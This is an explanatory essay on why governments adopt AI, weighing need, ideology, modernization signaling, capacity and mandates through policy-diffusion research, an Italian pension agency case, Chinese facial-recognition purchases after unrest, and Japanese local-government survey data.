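# Why governments adopt AI: need, ideology or the wish to look modern

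## What counts as adoption, and how its causes are measured

Government adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) means that public bodies, from town councils to defense ministries, start to use software for work that once took human judgment, such as reading benefit claims, choosing tax returns for audit or matching faces to police records. Governments differ widely in how soon they do this, and researchers disagree about why. Some think governments adopt AI when they have a problem it could relieve. Others point to the politics of whoever is in power, or to the wish to appear modern. Still others think motive matters less than whether a government has the staff, money and data to adopt AI, or has been ordered to by a higher authority.

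Forecasts of adoption depend on its main cause. If that cause is need, the governments under most strain should be the first to give real authority to advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose models and agents available at a given time). If it is orders from above, a single decree could change the pace of adoption within a year, and the strain on local offices would be a poor predictor of that pace.

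Political scientists studied why governments adopt ordinary laws long before anyone asked the same about AI, and much of the method comes from their work on the fifty US states. The states are well suited to this research because they share a constitution and many of the same problems but act separately, and the year each one passed a law is usually on record.

### Five causes of one purchase

A town whose building office buys software to read permit applications and draft decisions may have 900 unread applications and two clerks. This is an example of need, meaning a problem the technology could relieve, such as a backlog, a budget gap, a staff shortage or unrest.

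Ideology means the political commitments of voters, parties or regimes, as distinct from the problems they face. A council with no backlog may buy AI software because it won office by promising a smaller payroll. Ideology can also block a purchase, as when a council that distrusts automated decisions rejects the same software.

Modernization signaling means adopting a technology mainly to look up to date and legitimate to voters, peers, donors or investors. For example, a mayor might adopt AI because a neighboring city has just won a prize for digital services and the mayor wants one too.

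Institutional capacity is the staff, money, data, expertise and organization that let a government use a technology. For example, a town may buy an AI permit system because it keeps its old permits as searchable files and employs someone who can run the system. A nearby town with a worse backlog may buy nothing because its permits are still in boxes.

Finally, the state legislature may have told every town to process permits electronically by January. This is a mandate, an order from a higher authority that requires lower bodies to adopt or report something.

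Several of these can hold at once. In a list of purchases they all look the same: one contract, one date.

### The ladder of adoption

Adoption means a government's decision to start using a technology or policy. Governments can start in very different ways, which can be thought of as rungs on a ladder.

| Rung | What has happened | Where a researcher would look |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A government has declared, in a speech, strategy or law, that it will use the technology | Press releases, statute books |
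| Purchase | It has signed a contract | Procurement records |
| Pilot | A few offices are trying the tool for a limited time | Trial reports |
| Routine use | Staff rely on it in everyday work | Staff surveys; use case inventories, the public lists in which US federal agencies report their uses of AI |
| Consequential role | Its output decides or strongly shapes an outcome that matters to people's rights, safety, income or security | Case files, audits, court records |

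Researchers who study the spread of laws nearly always measure adoption by whether a law passed, though they have long known that passage can mean little. Gray (1973) conceded in *Innovation in the States*, a study of twelve laws, that a state may adopt a program and never fund it, or keep a law on the books and not enforce it. States also repeal laws, as Mississippi, South Carolina and Virginia did with compulsory school attendance. Researchers who study organizations use the word "decoupling" for a gap between what an organization formally announces and what it does.

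A cause can matter a great deal at one stage of adoption and not at all at the next. A mayor who wants to look modern gets most of what she wants by announcing a program, and that motive gives her little reason to train the clerks afterwards. Lack of capacity hardly affects the announcement, which a poor town can make as easily as a rich one, but it becomes an obstacle when a pilot has to become routine and the records turn out to be on paper. An order from above may secure a purchase by the deadline and nothing further. Ideology might matter most at the final stage, when software begins to determine who gets a benefit and the parties have something to disagree about. These are expectations, and some of them may prove wrong for AI.

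Suppose the wish to look modern raises the number of governments that announce an AI program from 10 in 100 to 20 in 100, and none of the extra ten goes beyond the announcement. A researcher who counts announcements will find that this wish doubled adoption, while one who counts routine use will find no effect. Both measurements are correct, so a claim about the causes of adoption means little unless the researcher specifies which stage of adoption was counted.

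### From league tables to yearly odds

The first systematic attempt to find out which American states lead in adopting new programs grew out of an internship program. Jack Walker, a young political scientist supervising interns in Michigan's capital, noticed that lawmakers often asked officials whether other states offered a precedent, as his former student Baumgartner (2006) recalls. Walker (1969) then gathered the years in which states had adopted 88 programs for *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*. Boehmke and Skinner (2012) explain how the scores are calculated in *State Policy Innovativeness Revisited*. A state's score on one program is the last adopter's year minus the state's own year, divided by the number of years between the first and last adoptions. If a program spread from 1920 to 1960 and a state adopted it in 1930, the score is 30/40, or 0.75. The state's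 innovation score is its average over all programs.

Richer states scored higher. Walker explained this by "slack", meaning that a government with spare money and skilled staff can experiment and survive a failure. Walker also expected size to help. In the terms above, this is an argument from capacity.

Gray objected that the average hides too much. Gray ranked the states by how early each had adopted twelve laws on education, welfare and civil rights, then compared the rankings pair by pair. If leadership were a fixed trait, a state near the top of one list would be near the top of the others. Only eleven of the 66 correlations reached 0.50, and sixteen were negative. California and New York tied for the best average, yet each had failed to adopt one of the twelve laws. South Dakota ranked last overall but was among the first ten states to adopt one of them. Only the civil rights laws had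 consistent leaders, with an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the education laws. Gray concluded that innovativeness is "issue- and time-specific at best."

Gray's figures on wealth partly agree with Walker's. In 34 of the 40 cases with income data, an early adopter was richer than the national average in the year it acted. Politics could matter too. In the elections before 1913, the Progressive party's candidates for governor averaged 15.2% of the vote in the 18 states that passed pensions for poor mothers that year, against 6.5% in the states that waited. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2022) uses far more data, covering over 700 state policies from seven decades. It finds that larger and richer states were only slightly more likely to go first, and that since 2000 political alignment has predicted the spread of policies better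 than geography has. So a government's early adoption of one technology is weak evidence that it will adopt the next one early.

The shape of the adoption curve does not settle whether governments influenced one another either. Adoptions of many innovations follow an S over time: slow, then fast, then slow. Gray tested a formula in which the yearly gain in adopters is b × A × (L − A), where A is the share of states that have adopted, L is the share that ever will, and b is the strength of contact between adopters and states that have yet to adopt. It fitted all twelve laws closely. But a simpler formula without contact did about as well for six of them, and an S can also arise when governments act independently. *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy* (Matthews and Boehmke 2026), a review of 25 years of such studies, uses the strict definition of diffusion, in which one government's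 choice must affect the choices of others and parallel action is not enough.

Earlier researchers tried to explain a state's place in the order of adoption with a single snapshot of its characteristics, so they might explain a decision made in 1980 with income figures from 1940. The field had no way to study why a particular state acted in a particular year. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, introduced event history analysis, a method that other researchers had applied to deaths, bankruptcies and job changes.

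The analyst begins by listing, for each year, the governments that could still adopt, known as the risk set. The set begins when the first government adopts, and each government leaves it after adopting. Every remaining government contributes one row of data per year, with a 1 if it adopted that year and a 0 if it did not. A government that has still not adopted when the data end has a 0 in every row. Walker had given such states the same score as the last adopter, as if they had adopted at the same time.

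The quantity to explain is the hazard, the probability that a government that has not yet adopted AI will do so in a given period. If 100 governments each have a yearly hazard of 3%, about 97 will not have adopted after one year, about 94 after two, and about 74 after ten (0.97^10 ≈ 0.74). About 26 will therefore have adopted within ten years. With a yearly hazard of 5%, about 40 will have adopted by then, 14 more than at 3%.

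A probability cannot go below zero or above one, so analysts do not add the effects of causes directly to the hazard. They turn it into odds, the chance of adopting divided by the chance of not adopting, and take the logarithm. On that scale the causes can simply add up. This is the logit formula, with h for the hazard:

ln(h / (1 − h)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Solving for the hazard gives

h = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

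Each x is something the analyst can measure about a government in that year, such as the size of its backlog, the party in power, or how many neighbors have already adopted. The constant a sets the starting level, and analysts usually add a term for the years since the first adoption, because the background rate of adoption changes over time. Each b is a coefficient, the change in the log odds of adoption that goes with one more unit of x when the other x's stay the same. Raising e to the power b gives the factor by which the odds multiply.

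A coefficient of about 0.53 multiplies the odds of adoption by 1.7, which raises a hazard of 3% to 5% and a hazard of 30% to 42%. A coefficient's effect in percentage points therefore depends on how likely the government already was to adopt.

### The lottery study

New Hampshire started the first modern state lottery in 1964, and by 1986, 27 states had one. Berry and Berry studied the 48 contiguous states over those years, a total of 857 state-years, of which 3% were adoptions. They used a probit formula, which replaces the logit curve with a very similar one taken from the normal distribution. The reasoning is the same, but the coefficients no longer convert into odds.

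Berry and Berry took their theory from the political scientist Lawrence Mohr, who argued that innovation depends on the motivation to innovate, the obstacles to it and the resources for overcoming them. For lotteries, they counted a strained budget and an approaching election as motivation. The obstacles were low incomes and a large fundamentalist population, which regards gambling as sinful. Neighboring states with lotteries were a resource because a state could see how those lotteries had worked out.

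States were more likely to adopt a lottery when more of their neighbors had one. In an election year, with the budget in poor shape and everything else average, a state's estimated chance of adopting was 2.1% if no bordering state had a lottery, 6.3% if two did, 15.2% if four did and 30% if six did. Later data show a similar pattern. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, followed lotteries to 2013, by which time 44 states had them. A general-purpose logit model gave a coefficient of around 3 on the share of neighbors that had adopted, so for a state with four neighbors, one more adoption among them roughly doubles its odds of adopting.

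States were most likely to adopt in the year of a governor's election and least likely in the year after, as one would expect if politicians thought the measure was popular.

The evidence that poor fiscal health led states to adopt lotteries is weaker than it is often described. Berry and Berry count the effect among their confirmed hypotheses, and Mallinson and Jansa, like many others, repeat that poor fiscal health predicted adoption. The coefficient has the expected sign, but its t-ratio (the estimate divided by its standard error) is −1.30, and the usual one-sided test requires about −1.65 for statistical significance. The estimated effect is imprecise but not trivial. For a state with two adopting neighbors, Berry and Berry's yearly probabilities imply about a 6% chance of adopting a lottery over a four-year term when the budget is in very good shape, and about 14% when it is in very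 bad shape. Other lottery studies don't settle the question. *The Geography, Economics, and Politics of Lottery Adoption* (2006), in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's review, names income, neighbors, election timing and religious opposition as the significant factors, while Lutter's *The adoption of lotteries in the United States, 1964–2007* does find a role for fiscal conditions. The model case for measuring the causes of adoption therefore offers firm evidence on neighbors and elections but only weak evidence on need.

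Berry and Berry also report that motivation and resources reinforce each other. Having four neighbors with lotteries raised a state's yearly chance of adopting one by only two percentage points in the year after an election, but by about 13 in an election year with a poor budget. The idea is plausible, and it matters to the dispute between motive and capacity because it implies that neither has much effect alone. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, since much of the pattern comes from the formula. Their equation has no separate term for the combination of motivation and resources, and a probit curve is nearly flat close to zero, so any factor will change the probability less in a state that was unlikely to adopt.

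### What hundreds of studies found

Researchers have since applied the method to abortion laws, electricity deregulation, marijuana and other policies. *What Do We Know About How Policies Spread?* (Mallinson 2021) summarizes a meta-analysis, which pools results across studies, of 507 statistical models from 185 articles on the American states published between 1990 and 2018. On average, a state was more likely to adopt a policy when its neighbors had done so, and less likely the further its politics lay from those of earlier adopters. More liberal state governments were also more likely to adopt. Republican control and divided government, where the parties split control of the governorship and legislature, both reduced the chance of adoption. Berry and Berry, however, had found that divided governments were more likely to adopt lotteries.

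The results behind these averages vary by type of policy. Citizens' liberalism seemed to drive the adoption of regulatory policies. On moral questions, states followed their neighbors and ideologically similar states. Policies on how government itself runs are probably the most similar to buying AI for government offices. States were more likely to adopt these policies when their neighbors had done so or when citizens could initiate ballot measures, and less likely when the federal government intervened.

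Published estimates of the neighbor effect are probably too large. Mallinson found signs that studies with null results on neighbors and on ideological distance had gone unpublished. Mallinson and Jansa ran one standard model on 83 policies that had reached at least 42 states. Only 22 of the policies showed a statistically significant neighbor effect in any of the time windows tried, and results from the early years of a policy's spread often changed later.

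Capacity gets less attention in this literature than its importance to the argument warrants. The closest thing to a standard measure is legislative professionalism, meaning how well paid, well staffed and close to full-time a state's legislature is. Mallinson notes that researchers do not always include professionalism or ideology, even though both should matter across many kinds of policy. If richer states have more professional legislatures, the income coefficient in a model that omits professionalism will include part of its effect.

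### Why motives are hard to read

Researchers in this tradition never observe a motive. They infer it from the conditions that go with early adoption dates. Even the best-established finding, the neighbor effect, has several possible explanations. Matthews and Boehmke list four ways in which one government's choice can influence another's: imitation, learning, coercion and competition. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) explains that lotteries spread partly through competition, because residents were driving across the border to buy tickets and their home states feared losing revenue. A state that adopted a lottery for this reason was responding at least partly to a budget need, even if it appeared to be copying its neighbors.

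Governments can also copy from a source that a map of neighbors would not show. Walker records that seventeen states copied an Arkansas price-control statute word for word or nearly so. The Arkansas text reproduced a model from the National Association of Retail Druggists.

Income is just as ambiguous. Berry and Berry treat low income as an obstacle to adopting a lottery, because politicians in a poor state will doubt that residents can buy enough tickets. In a note, they add that the same coefficient could arise because richer residents want more public services, so the state needs more revenue. Income could therefore measure either a state's capacity or its need.

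More data of the same kind would not necessarily help, because the possible causes are correlated with one another. Rich states tend to have larger administrations, more professional legislatures and, in recent decades, Democratic majorities. A regression can separate the effect of wealth from that of party only by using poor Democratic states and rich Republican ones, and there are not many of these among the fifty states. Walker warned early on that strong relationships in state data are often only a result of how distinctive the South is, and removed the eleven former Confederate states as a check. The correlations held among the other 39 states, but almost all of them shrank substantially among the eleven Southern ones.

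Berry and Berry considered asking officials why they adopted a policy, but thought this impractical where adoptions stretch over decades, since the people responsible in the early states have often left or have "untrustworthy memories." A bigger problem is that officials who have bought a system have an incentive to cite a backlog rather than a desire for publicity, so their stated reasons will lean toward need whatever the truth was. Scholars can rationalize as well. Berry and Berry found that divided governments were more likely to adopt lotteries, contrary to their prediction, and suggested that unified governments prefer to use their power for a real tax increase. That may be right, but they thought of it after seeing the result.

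The timing of adoption gives some evidence of motive without relying on anyone's testimony. The election-year peak in lottery adoptions is evidence of credit-seeking. Adoption that follows a worsening backlog points to need, and a cluster of adoptions at a deadline points to a mandate. But timing can be hard to interpret. Gray traced the spread of merit systems, which fill jobs by qualification instead of patronage, in state welfare departments. Nine states had one before the Social Security Act of 1935, another 32 adopted one after the act passed, and the last seven did so after the federal Social Security Board succeeded in making merit systems a requirement. The requirement explains the last seven adoptions, but the dates alone can't show whether the 32 states wanted merit systems, wanted to please Washington or saw the requirement coming.

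## The case that governments adopt AI because they need it

According to the need explanation, most agencies stick to their routines and look for a new tool only when their results fall short of what they, their legislature or the public expects. Researchers call that shortfall a performance gap. If the explanation is right, backlogs, aging populations, staff losses and budget cuts should predict which governments adopt AI.

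### From shortfall to purchase

The idea comes from organization theory. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that managers look for new methods only when they miss a target, rather than constantly comparing every available method. They set the target from past results or from what similar organizations achieve. When they miss it, they search first near the problem and among methods they already know, and they stop at the first option that looks good enough.

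A hypothetical benefits office must by law decide each claim within 30 days. Its 50 caseworkers each decide 200 claims a month, which just covers the 10,000 that arrive. Ten caseworkers retire, and a hiring freeze prevents the office from replacing them. It now decides 8,000 claims a month, so the backlog grows by 2,000 a month. After four months the backlog is 8,000 claims, a full month's work, and the office starts to miss its deadline. The manager tries overtime, then borrows staff from another department, then calls the office's software supplier, which also sells a tool that reads the documents attached to claims.

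A gap can also open because the target rises. If the legislature cuts the deadline to 15 days, the office has a problem even if nobody retires. Such a law creates a need because it sets the result and lets the office choose the method, whereas a mandate to adopt AI would dictate the method.

Several predictions distinguish this explanation from its rivals. If need drives adoption, governments should adopt AI within months of a decline in performance, at any point in the election calendar and whether or not neighboring governments have adopted it. The office in trouble should get the tool, so a town with a permit backlog should buy permit software rather than a chatbot for the mayor's web page. A rich, well-staffed agency that meets its targets should buy little, even though it could afford more. Managers should fund whatever else the tool requires, and staff should use it. If new hiring clears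 the backlog before the purchase, interest in the tool should fade.

### Italy's social security institute

Italy's National Social Security Institute, INPS, has the kind of problem the theory describes. It manages about 20.5 million pensions and more than 500 benefit programs, and two thirds of the country's residents are registered with it. Italy has 647 pensioners for every 1,000 workers, and long hiring freezes have left fewer staff to handle a growing workload.

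Paglieri, Scalabrini and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence adoption in public organisations*, studied how INPS came to adopt AI. Between August and October 2025 they interviewed ten senior executives and advisers, read the institute's strategy documents and directives, and took figures for its leading projects from its computer systems. They chose INPS as an extreme case, reasoning that causes are easier to see where the pressure is strongest. They measured adoption by a list of 47 projects, of which 17 were in operation and 22 in development. None used generative AI.

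Paglieri and colleagues conclude that demographic pressure and legal duty together started the adoption, while technology and organization determined how it proceeded. Article 38 of the Italian constitution guarantees social protection, so INPS cannot respond to a staff shortage by serving fewer pensioners. "It was not a choice, but a necessity that transformed into an opportunity," one interviewee said. Paglieri and colleagues expect need to compel adoption in this way only when the law fixes the level of service, outside pressure makes the old way of working unsustainable, and cutting the service is legally or politically impossible. These conditions are a useful limit on the theory, because an agency can also close a performance gap by lowering its target, as many offices do when they let queues grow.

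The pressure was the same for tools that deal with the public and tools that staff use internally, but the obstacles differed. Chatbots answer about 60% of routine enquiries, which frees staff for disability claims and complicated contribution histories. The main obstacle for public tools was whether citizens would trust them, and a misdirected enquiry wastes someone's time at worst. Internal systems sort certified email, check documents and flag suspected fraud. Unions and employee councils mattered more for these systems, and so did the law, because a false fraud flag can lead to a pensioner losing a benefit. In 2024 inspectors found irregularities worth €898.7 million in 82% of 9,701 AI-supported inspections. Judging how much the software added would require the success rate of inspections chosen by hand. Inspectors still investigate and decide each case.

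The case supports the need explanation less firmly than its conclusion suggests. General pressure on resources cannot explain why 21 of the 47 projects were chatbots and other language tools. The paper attributes that to the priority managers gave to services for the public. The time saved was also modest. Four flagship systems saved an estimated 233,000 hours, a year's work for about 133 people. Well over half of those hours came from the email sorter over four and a half years, equivalent to about 17 people working full-time throughout that period.

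The testimony comes from executives, who have an incentive to describe their purchases as necessary. The paper discloses that one of the researchers worked with INPS from 2008 to 2020 for one of its main technology suppliers. INPS also had unusual advantages. It has treated computing as core business since the 1970s, holds records on 95% of the national workforce, and closed 2024 with a surplus of €15 billion. Paglieri and colleagues did not compare it with an equally strained agency that lacked these advantages, and they call their propositions conjectures for others to test.

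### Unrest and facial recognition in China

A better test would cover many governments, use a need that rises and falls quickly, and rule out other causes. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) came close to this with a study of facial recognition in China, where the need was the regime's need to keep control.

They began with 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 in a database that China's Ministry of Finance maintains. They matched the sellers to a list of 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition AI, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. One, from 2018, was for a police department system in Heilongjiang that had to cover at least 30 million people. To measure unrest, they used GDELT, a project that uses computers to extract events from news reports around the world. This gave them 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between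 2014 and 2020, each placed in a prefecture, the level of government below the province.

The basic equation is

purchases(i, t+1) = β × unrest(i, t) + α(t) + γ(i) + controls

where i is a prefecture and t a quarter of the year. The term γ(i) absorbs everything permanent about a prefecture, such as its location, and α(t) absorbs anything that affected the whole country in a given quarter, such as a new national program. What remains in β is the link between a prefecture's unusually restless quarters and its purchases in the quarter that followed. The controls include local income, population and government revenue.

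The estimate of β is 0.20, with unrest and contracts both measured in standard deviations, a measure of how much each typically varies. One standard deviation of unrest is about 18 events in a quarter, which is a lot when the average is 2.4. An increase that large goes with roughly 0.7 more facial-recognition contracts in the next quarter, against an average of 1.7. The timing also fits a performance gap, since purchases were only slightly higher in the quarters before unrest, jumped in the quarter after it, and then fell back.

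Rapid growth might increase both unrest in a prefecture and its government's purchases of technology. To deal with such hidden causes, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets, and it matters most on days when people elsewhere in China are protesting. They used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations of 18 weather measures and same-day unrest elsewhere that best predicted local unrest, then estimated how purchases varied with the predicted unrest alone. The estimates rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. However, the procedure divides the data at random, and across 100 different divisions the median estimate was 0.24, which is closer to the simple estimate. The method also assumes that storms affect purchases only through unrest. Storms could also affect purchases by reducing local income and tax revenue, but controlling for both hardly changed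 the result.

Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, and these purchases peaked in the same quarter as their AI purchases. A year after buying the AI, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. A department that wanted facial recognition for show would have little reason to reorganize its staff around it. The contracts show only that police bought the systems, but the camera purchases and the changes in hiring suggest that they used them.

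Testing whether the systems reduced later unrest is harder, because police buy them where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison would make the software look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that usually sets off unrest had less effect where police already had more AI. One more standard deviation of past purchases reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a larger stock of AI and cameras together reduced it by about half. The first result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in one version and passes it once they control for population. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no significant difference, so a general taste for technology among local officials is an unlikely explanation. Reported events could still have fallen because more were hidden, but Beraja and colleagues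 respond that the pattern was similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors would probably treat differently.

This is the best evidence that need drives governments to buy AI, but it also shows how much the conclusion depends on whose need a researcher counts. Some of the recorded events were residents' demands for material aid or a change of policy, and the purchase met the government's need to be free of their protests. According to a translators' note to *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, by a Chinese state think tank, many local governments using large AI models concentrate on detecting and suppressing disturbances early. The question of whose need counts also arises in democracies, where researchers found that citizen demand did not drive e-government. An agency that buys AI to shorten a queue may help the people waiting, but it does so because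 its managers have to answer for the delay.

Unrest is also an unusually favorable case for the theory that need drives adoption, because it is sudden, alarms superiors, and falls to an agency that the Chinese state funds generously. A pension backlog grows over years and has none of these features.

### Staff shortages in Japan

Few statistical tests directly compare ordinary needs, such as workload or staff shortages, with AI adoption. The closest thing to such a test comes from Japan, where the population is shrinking and local governments are short of workers. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications asks all 1,788 local governments every year whether they use AI, and all of them answered for *Status of Introduction of Generative AI in Local Governments* (2026). The ministry counts a service as adopted if a local government uses it as office-wide policy. The table combines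 these results with figures from the previous edition (2025).

| Share that had adopted generative AI | December 2023 | December 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefectures | 51% | 87% | 100% |
| Designated cities (20 large cities with extra powers) | 40% | 90% | 100% |
| Other municipalities | 8% | 30% | 46% |

Small towns are among the last to adopt AI, but they should be among the first if staff shortage were the main cause. The same was true of earlier kinds of AI. *An Exploratory Study of the Challenges and Drivers of AI Adoption in Local Governments* (Wang and Sudo, 2024), a study of 2022 data for the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, reports that the 895 local governments without AI had an average of about 17,700 residents. Those that had adopted or were testing it averaged from about 112,000 to 160,000, depending on which obstacles they named. Only 37% of the governments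 without AI had won a national grant for digital projects, compared with around 70% of the others.

Wang and Sudo also found almost no difference in size between adopters and testers that complained of a staff shortage and those that did not. Both groups averaged about 130,000 residents. Those that complained of a tight budget were only slightly smaller than the rest. But these averages have no controls, and they cannot show how a shortage affects the chance of adopting AI.

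Small local governments are more likely than large ones to value automation for lowering labor costs. Hamaguchi (2022), in *Size Matters in Municipal Digital Transformation*, surveyed 747 Japanese local governments in late 2021 about digital technology in general. Among those with fewer than 50,000 residents, 34% ranked lower labor costs through automation among the most valuable benefits, compared with 8% of the large ones. But 21% of the small governments had reviewed how they organize their work as a result of going digital, compared with 72% of the large ones.

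Elsewhere, too, officials give the same shortage as both a reason to adopt AI and an obstacle to it. *AI at the Local Level* (Grace, 2026) reports a survey by Tyler Technologies, which sells software to American local governments. City leaders were looking for AI that could support overstretched teams. ICMA, an association of city and county managers, reports that 63% of the survey's municipal respondents called limited expertise or staffing the biggest barrier. Only 54 municipal officials took part, so this is weak evidence at best. Participants in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in British public services, described schools and local authorities as "resource-starved" and said that only councils with enough capacity could follow best practice.

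Need may therefore be greatest where money and skills are scarcest, and this is the most serious objection to the theory. Need could still encourage adoption, even if governments with greater need adopt AI less often. Suppose 80 of 100 small towns and 20 of 100 large cities have a bad backlog, and a backlog raises the adoption rate from 5% to 15% in the towns and from 40% to 60% in the cities. Then 24 of the 100 governments with a backlog adopt AI (12 towns and 12 cities), compared with 33 of the 100 without one (1 town and 32 cities). A researcher who ignored size would conclude that backlogs discourage adoption, although they encourage it in both groups.

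Controlling for size fixes this example, but staff shortages still have two opposing effects on adoption. A vacancy makes a manager want the software but also removes the person who would have installed it. A single coefficient on staff shortage combines these effects, so it can be zero even when both are large. Beraja and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because they compared each prefecture with itself, and unrest does not take away the police department's technicians. A comparable study of staffing would need shocks that raise the workload without reducing the staff, such as a sudden legal change that doubles the number of claims.

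Local need can also lead a higher level of government to act. In July 2026, the same ministry began to study AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for local governments short of workers, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Weighing AI Agents for Understaffed Local Govts* (2026). One of its examples is the follow-up work after a resident changes address. Staff would approve and monitor what the agents do, and the study group will discuss how much autonomy to allow. Its final report is due around summer 2027. Local governments hardly use agents at present except in trials, so when the towns with the greatest shortage get them may depend on the ministry.

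### When the tool comes first

Another objection is that an agency gets the tool first and then names a problem for it. James March also helped develop this idea in the 1970s, when he and his colleagues Michael Cohen and Johan Olsen described organizations in which people have a favorite solution and wait for a problem that will justify it.

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and Shenzhen's city government soon offered services based on it to all its agencies at once. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) reports that at least 72 local governments in China had deployed DeepSeek by late March. Their backlogs cannot all have worsened in the same ten weeks, and one office's need does not explain why every office received the tool.

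Japan's figures raise the same doubt. The number of local governments using or testing older, non-generative AI rose from 961 to 1,161 between the 2023 and 2025 rounds, according to the ministry's *Promotion of AI and RPA Utilization in Local Governments* (2026). Generative AI spread from 8% to 46% of ordinary municipalities over the same period. The shortage of workers was the same for both technologies, so it can't explain why generative AI spread faster. Generative AI probably spread faster because it was cheaper and easier to use. The most common answer for the cost of introducing it was zero yen, given 705 times, although 366 governments entered zero because they did not know the cost.

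The use of AI that local governments named most often was drafting speeches of greeting, followed by summarizing minutes and preparing answers for the assembly. These tasks do take time. One city of 51,000 people reported that AI had cut its monthly work on drafting such texts from 190 hours to 51, though the ministry deliberately picked examples with large savings. But drafting greetings is not among a town's most serious problems.

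A defender of the need explanation can reply that the shortages were chronic, and that governments with chronic shortages adopt AI once an affordable tool is available. On this view, supply explains the timing and need explains which governments adopt. This is reasonable, and probably right for general-purpose tools, but it gives up the prediction about timing that made the theory easy to test. The theory can still predict differences between governments. If two towns of equal size and wealth can get the same free tool in the same month, the one that has lost more staff should adopt it first. The ministry's survey names each local government's status, so a researcher could test this by linking the answers to staffing records.

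Dated records from before the first meeting with a vendor, such as complaints, overtime bills and missed deadlines, are better evidence of need than officials' own accounts. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), one city employee said that the city "has never purchased anything AI related", while colleagues said it had. Staff disagreed about whether a purchase took place, so their accounts of why it did deserve even less confidence. The records must predate the purchase because almost every government has a backlog somewhere. If researchers can pick the backlog after they have seen the purchase, no case could ever count against the theory that governments adopt AI because they need it.

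## The case that ideology decides who adopts

If ideology drives adoption, whether a town buys AI depends much more on its governing party's view of what government should do than on the size of its backlog. Adopters should then be more alike in which party governs them than in the problems they face. Adoption should change soon after an election changes who governs, and it should bear little relation to how many people the technology would help. American state laws now spread in roughly this way. The evidence on governments' own use of AI is thinner, and most of it suggests that politics affects which systems governments buy, from whom and for what, more than whether they buy any.

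### How party overtook geography

The 2025 version of *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* tracks 602 laws across the 48 contiguous states from the 1950s to 2020. DellaVigna and Kim used a logit hazard model to find out whether a state becomes more likely to adopt a law after similar states adopt it, and which kind of similarity matters most. They compared four kinds: distance; a mix of population, income and employment; the Republican share of the vote in the last two presidential elections; and party control of the state government (all Democratic, all Republican or divided).

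To put the four factors on one scale, they asked how surprising the pattern of earlier adoptions was. Suppose a state has not adopted a law and 16 of the other 47 have. If those 16 were scattered at random, about five of them should be among the 15 nearest states. The score is the probability that a random scatter would put fewer adopters in that group than it really contains, minus the probability that it would put more. With five adopters nearby, the two probabilities are 0.38 and 0.37, so the score is 0.01. With ten it is 0.998, and with none it is close to −1. For population and income, and for vote share, the 15 most similar states replace the 15 nearest. For party control, the comparison group is every state with the same kind of government.

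| Coefficient on earlier adoption by states similar in | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population, income and employment | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Distance | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Republican vote share | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Party control of state government | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The coefficients for party control apply to states where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers. Divided states were no more likely to pass a law after other divided states had adopted one.

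In the 2010s a state had on average about a 5% chance of adopting a given law in a given year. For a state with unified government, moving the party-control score from 0 to +1 multiplies the odds by e^0.64, or about 1.9, which raises that chance to about 9%. If these rates held for ten years, about 61 in 100 such states would adopt, compared with 40 in 100 at a score of 0. A score of −1 would lower the yearly chance to 2.7%, and only 24 in 100 would adopt over ten years. With the 1970s coefficient, a move from 0 to +1 would raise a 5% chance only to 5.6%. The effect of geography also grew, but more slowly than that of party. Its coefficient was 0.42 in the 2010s, its highest in the table, which would raise a 5% chance to 7.4%.

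DellaVigna and Kim do not read these estimates as causal. Two Republican states may pass the same law because the same lobbyist visited both, without either state influencing the other. Their better evidence on cause comes from 118 occasions between 1990 and 2020 when one party gained full control of a state's government. Over the next four years, the yearly chance of adopting a law that leaned toward that party rose by about two percentage points relative to laws that leaned the other way. The chance of adopting laws that leaned neither way did not rise, so the change in control affected only laws on which the parties differed. Between 1950 and 1989, 141 such changes in control had no partisan effect.

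Voters' opinions account for little of this. For 33 states with enough survey data, DellaVigna and Kim added measures of how similar voters' policy views were in each pair of states and how many people moved between them. With these measures included, the coefficient on vote share in the 2000s and 2010s fell from 0.41 to 0.29, but the one on party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They conclude that parties have probably imposed much of the change from above. This suggests that forecasters should look at who holds office before they look at opinion polls.

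### Food stamps and Medicaid

Two welfare programs half a century apart show how the change affected the role of need. Congress passed the Food Stamp Act in 1964, after a pilot that began in 1961. Counties set up the programs and the federal government paid for the benefits. Economists had already found that counties with more vulnerable residents joined earlier, and DellaVigna and Kim found that a county's vote in the 1960 presidential election did not predict when it joined. Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, followed a similar pattern at first. Federal money became available in January 1966, and 37 states joined within two years, in an order that their politics did not predict.

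The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law, later offered states money to extend Medicaid to adults earning up to 138% of the poverty line. The federal government paid the full cost of newly eligible people through 2016 and at least 90% after that. States that voted more heavily Republican were more likely to delay or refuse, even though a larger share of their residents stood to gain, so the order of adoption was close to the reverse of the order of need.

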